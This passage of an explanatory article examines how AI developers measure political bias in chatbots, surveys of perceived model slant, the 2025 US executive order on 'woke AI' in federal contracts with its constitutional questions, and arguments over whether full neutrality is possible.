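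OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of bias. The sample covered all topics, including recipes and computer code. Anthropic found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses did, OpenAI's upper limit would be about one in 575 political responses, which is still low but much less reassuring than one in 10,000.

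The test measures whether a model meets OpenAI's own standard of objectivity, so it cannot show whether that standard is slanted. A refusal that the Model Spec justifies does not count as bias, even if a critic thinks the rule behind it is unfair. The grader was also one of the models under test. In addition, the liberal and conservative questions differ in more than their political slant. The charged conservative question about the border includes a proposal to use the military, while the liberal one is about why the government is spending money on border security. Some of the difference between sides may therefore come from the questions.

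OpenAI developed the test mainly for American English and left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could introduce its own slant. The Decoder also pointed out that the framework reflects OpenAI's internal definitions.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares two sides more directly. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, including requests for essays, stories and jokes, on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

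| Model | Date of result | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | Yes | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% |

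Mythos 5.1 improved mainly on humorous stories with a political position and on requests to persuade the user. It refused 2.1% of the political requests, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

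The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm a score of 99%. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

The 2025 comparison between companies was not entirely equal, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test also covered mainly American politics and only one reply at a time, so it would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation.

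Claude's grading of its own replies is less of a concern because GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the model graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score of 66% is therefore less certain than the other scores.

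A high score also doesn't show whether the remaining failures favour one party. At 98.3%, roughly 23 of the 1,350 pairs would be uneven. The model is slightly inconsistent if 12 of those favour Democrats and 11 favour Republicans, but it has a small, systematic bias if all 23 favour the same party. Now that scores are so close to 100%, publishing which party the remaining failures favour would be more useful than another small improvement in the score.

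### What users perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked members of the public to compare the anonymised answers and judge their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and the difference was largest among Republicans.

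A correct answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes it, so perceptions of slant are a weak measure of accuracy. That probably does not explain most of the results here, because the questions were largely about competing values and many Democrats saw a slant towards their own side. But the study does not show whether the slant came from the training data, the people who rated answers during training, deliberate choices or something else. Whether a complaint about a company's motives is justified depends on the cause.

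A model can pass a paired-prompt test, which checks whether both sides get the same help, and still look slanted in the perception study, which tests how it answers when nobody has told it which side to take. It might write equally good essays for and against rent control but lean towards one side when a user asks whether rent control works, and form rules don't affect either result.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

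In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It gave the Gemini pictures as an example of the problem and set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models should be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

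The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It lets vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. A published model specification can therefore help a company win government business.

The White House's budget office issued its guidance in December 2025. Agencies must include the principles in contracts for language models, and the guidance gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply basic documentation, including their acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles.

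In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that went further by barring AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause would affect form rules as well as content rules, since a developer's ban on unlabelled voice clones is also a discretionary policy.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall complained that the administration wanted to make AI "free from ideological bias" but had not yet explained how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid government censorship. Disclosure partly avoids the measurement problem, because an agency can read a company's rules without agreeing on a bias score. But to cancel a contract over biased answers, an agency still has to decide what counts as bias.

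A requirement to be neutral is itself a content-based rule, because an official has to read a model's answers to judge whether they are balanced and decide which views a balanced answer should include. The order also names a set of ideas associated with one side of American politics and none associated with the other. If a later president banned "ideological dogmas such as border security", many supporters of the present order would object. A general law requiring neutrality would face serious constitutional problems. The legal scholar Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to laws that impose viewpoint neutrality on chatbots, and to strike them down. *Moody* supports this prediction because it protects private speakers who take sides.

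Defenders of the order reply that the government is only choosing what to buy. An agency that needs a model to draft letters about tax refunds can require one that does not produce campaign messages for anybody. The Supreme Court has given the government considerable freedom over speech it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it allowed the government to fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion.

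That freedom has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme as well as within it.

The reply is therefore strongest if the principles apply only to the version of a model that agencies use. A developer could give federal customers a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot alone. If the developer had to retrain the model that everyone uses, the government would in effect be using its contracts to change what private citizens can read. Disclosure requirements, which Lyons expects courts to review more leniently, are easier to defend than requirements to be balanced.

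### Whether full neutrality is possible

In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued that full political neutrality in AI is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Training data contain political views, and so do developers' choices about what to reward. Any answer also includes some facts and leaves out others. Even a refusal can favour the status quo, and OpenAI makes the same argument about avoiding sensitive topics.

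Word choice is a simple example. A model writing about people who live in a country without permission might call them "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorised". Supporters of strict enforcement and supporters of amnesty dispute these terms, and a model cannot write much about the subject without choosing one. Alternating between them would suggest that all are equally fair, which is also disputed.

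The developers' tests partly support this argument. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its idea of objectivity did not score zero for bias. Anthropic acknowledges that the more aspects of a reply a test compares, the fewer models will count as even-handed.

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop trying. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they discuss ways to approximate it, including:

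- refusing or avoiding a political question;
- presenting several reasonable views;
- being open about a model's slant;
- offering people a range of models with different views.

Each of these has drawbacks. Refusal makes the model less useful, for instance, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Having many models would help only if they leaned different ways, and in the perception study nearly all of them leaned the same way. Hall thinks competition between models could produce either a healthy range of informed political views or an information system that billionaires control.

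One reply to the impossibility argument is that perfect neutrality is too high a standard. No judge is perfectly impartial, but some are much fairer than others, and a litigant has good reason to care about the difference. Similarly, a model that gives equally good help on 98% of pairs is fairer than one that does so on 66%, even if neither is neutral in every sense.

Another reply is that a developer can promise neutral reasons for its rules, though not neutral effects. Almost any rule helps some people more than others, but a developer can promise not to adopt a rule because of whom it helps. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Ward*. The reply works well for form rules but less well for a model's answers. If a slant comes from the training data, the developer may have had no political reason for it, but the user still receives a slanted answer.

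Sceptics can still object that somebody has to choose how to measure approximate neutrality, and that the choice is political. OpenAI counts a model as biased if it expresses political opinions, but a user might prefer an open opinion to a hidden one. Anthropic weights all 150 topics equally, so minor issues count as much as the ones that decide elections. There is no neutral way to make these choices. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can at least rerun the test with different ones.

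### Whether people accept neutral rules that go against them

Nobody seems to have tested whether people accept a model's refusal more readily when the rule behind it is neutral. The nearest evidence comes from the 1980s, when the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Their views of these authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair, not just on whether they had won. But fair treatment in that research included being heard and treated with respect, which a short refusal from a chatbot does not offer.

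Surveys about social media suggest that people can agree to apply a rule evenly and still disagree about having it. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Americans decided what to do about false posts on four topics. They chose to remove the posts in most cases, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. The party of the person who had posted made little difference to these choices, but Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts on each of the four topics.

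Disagreement about facts does not fully explain that gap. In an experiment published in 2023 by Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. Enforcing a rule even-handedly would not satisfy someone who sees the rule itself as censorship.

Both of these studies concern content rules. A form rule may start with broader support, since most people in Meta's survey favoured labels on AI fakes of people speaking. But Meta asked them about labels in general, not about how they would feel if most of the labels ended up on their own party's videos.
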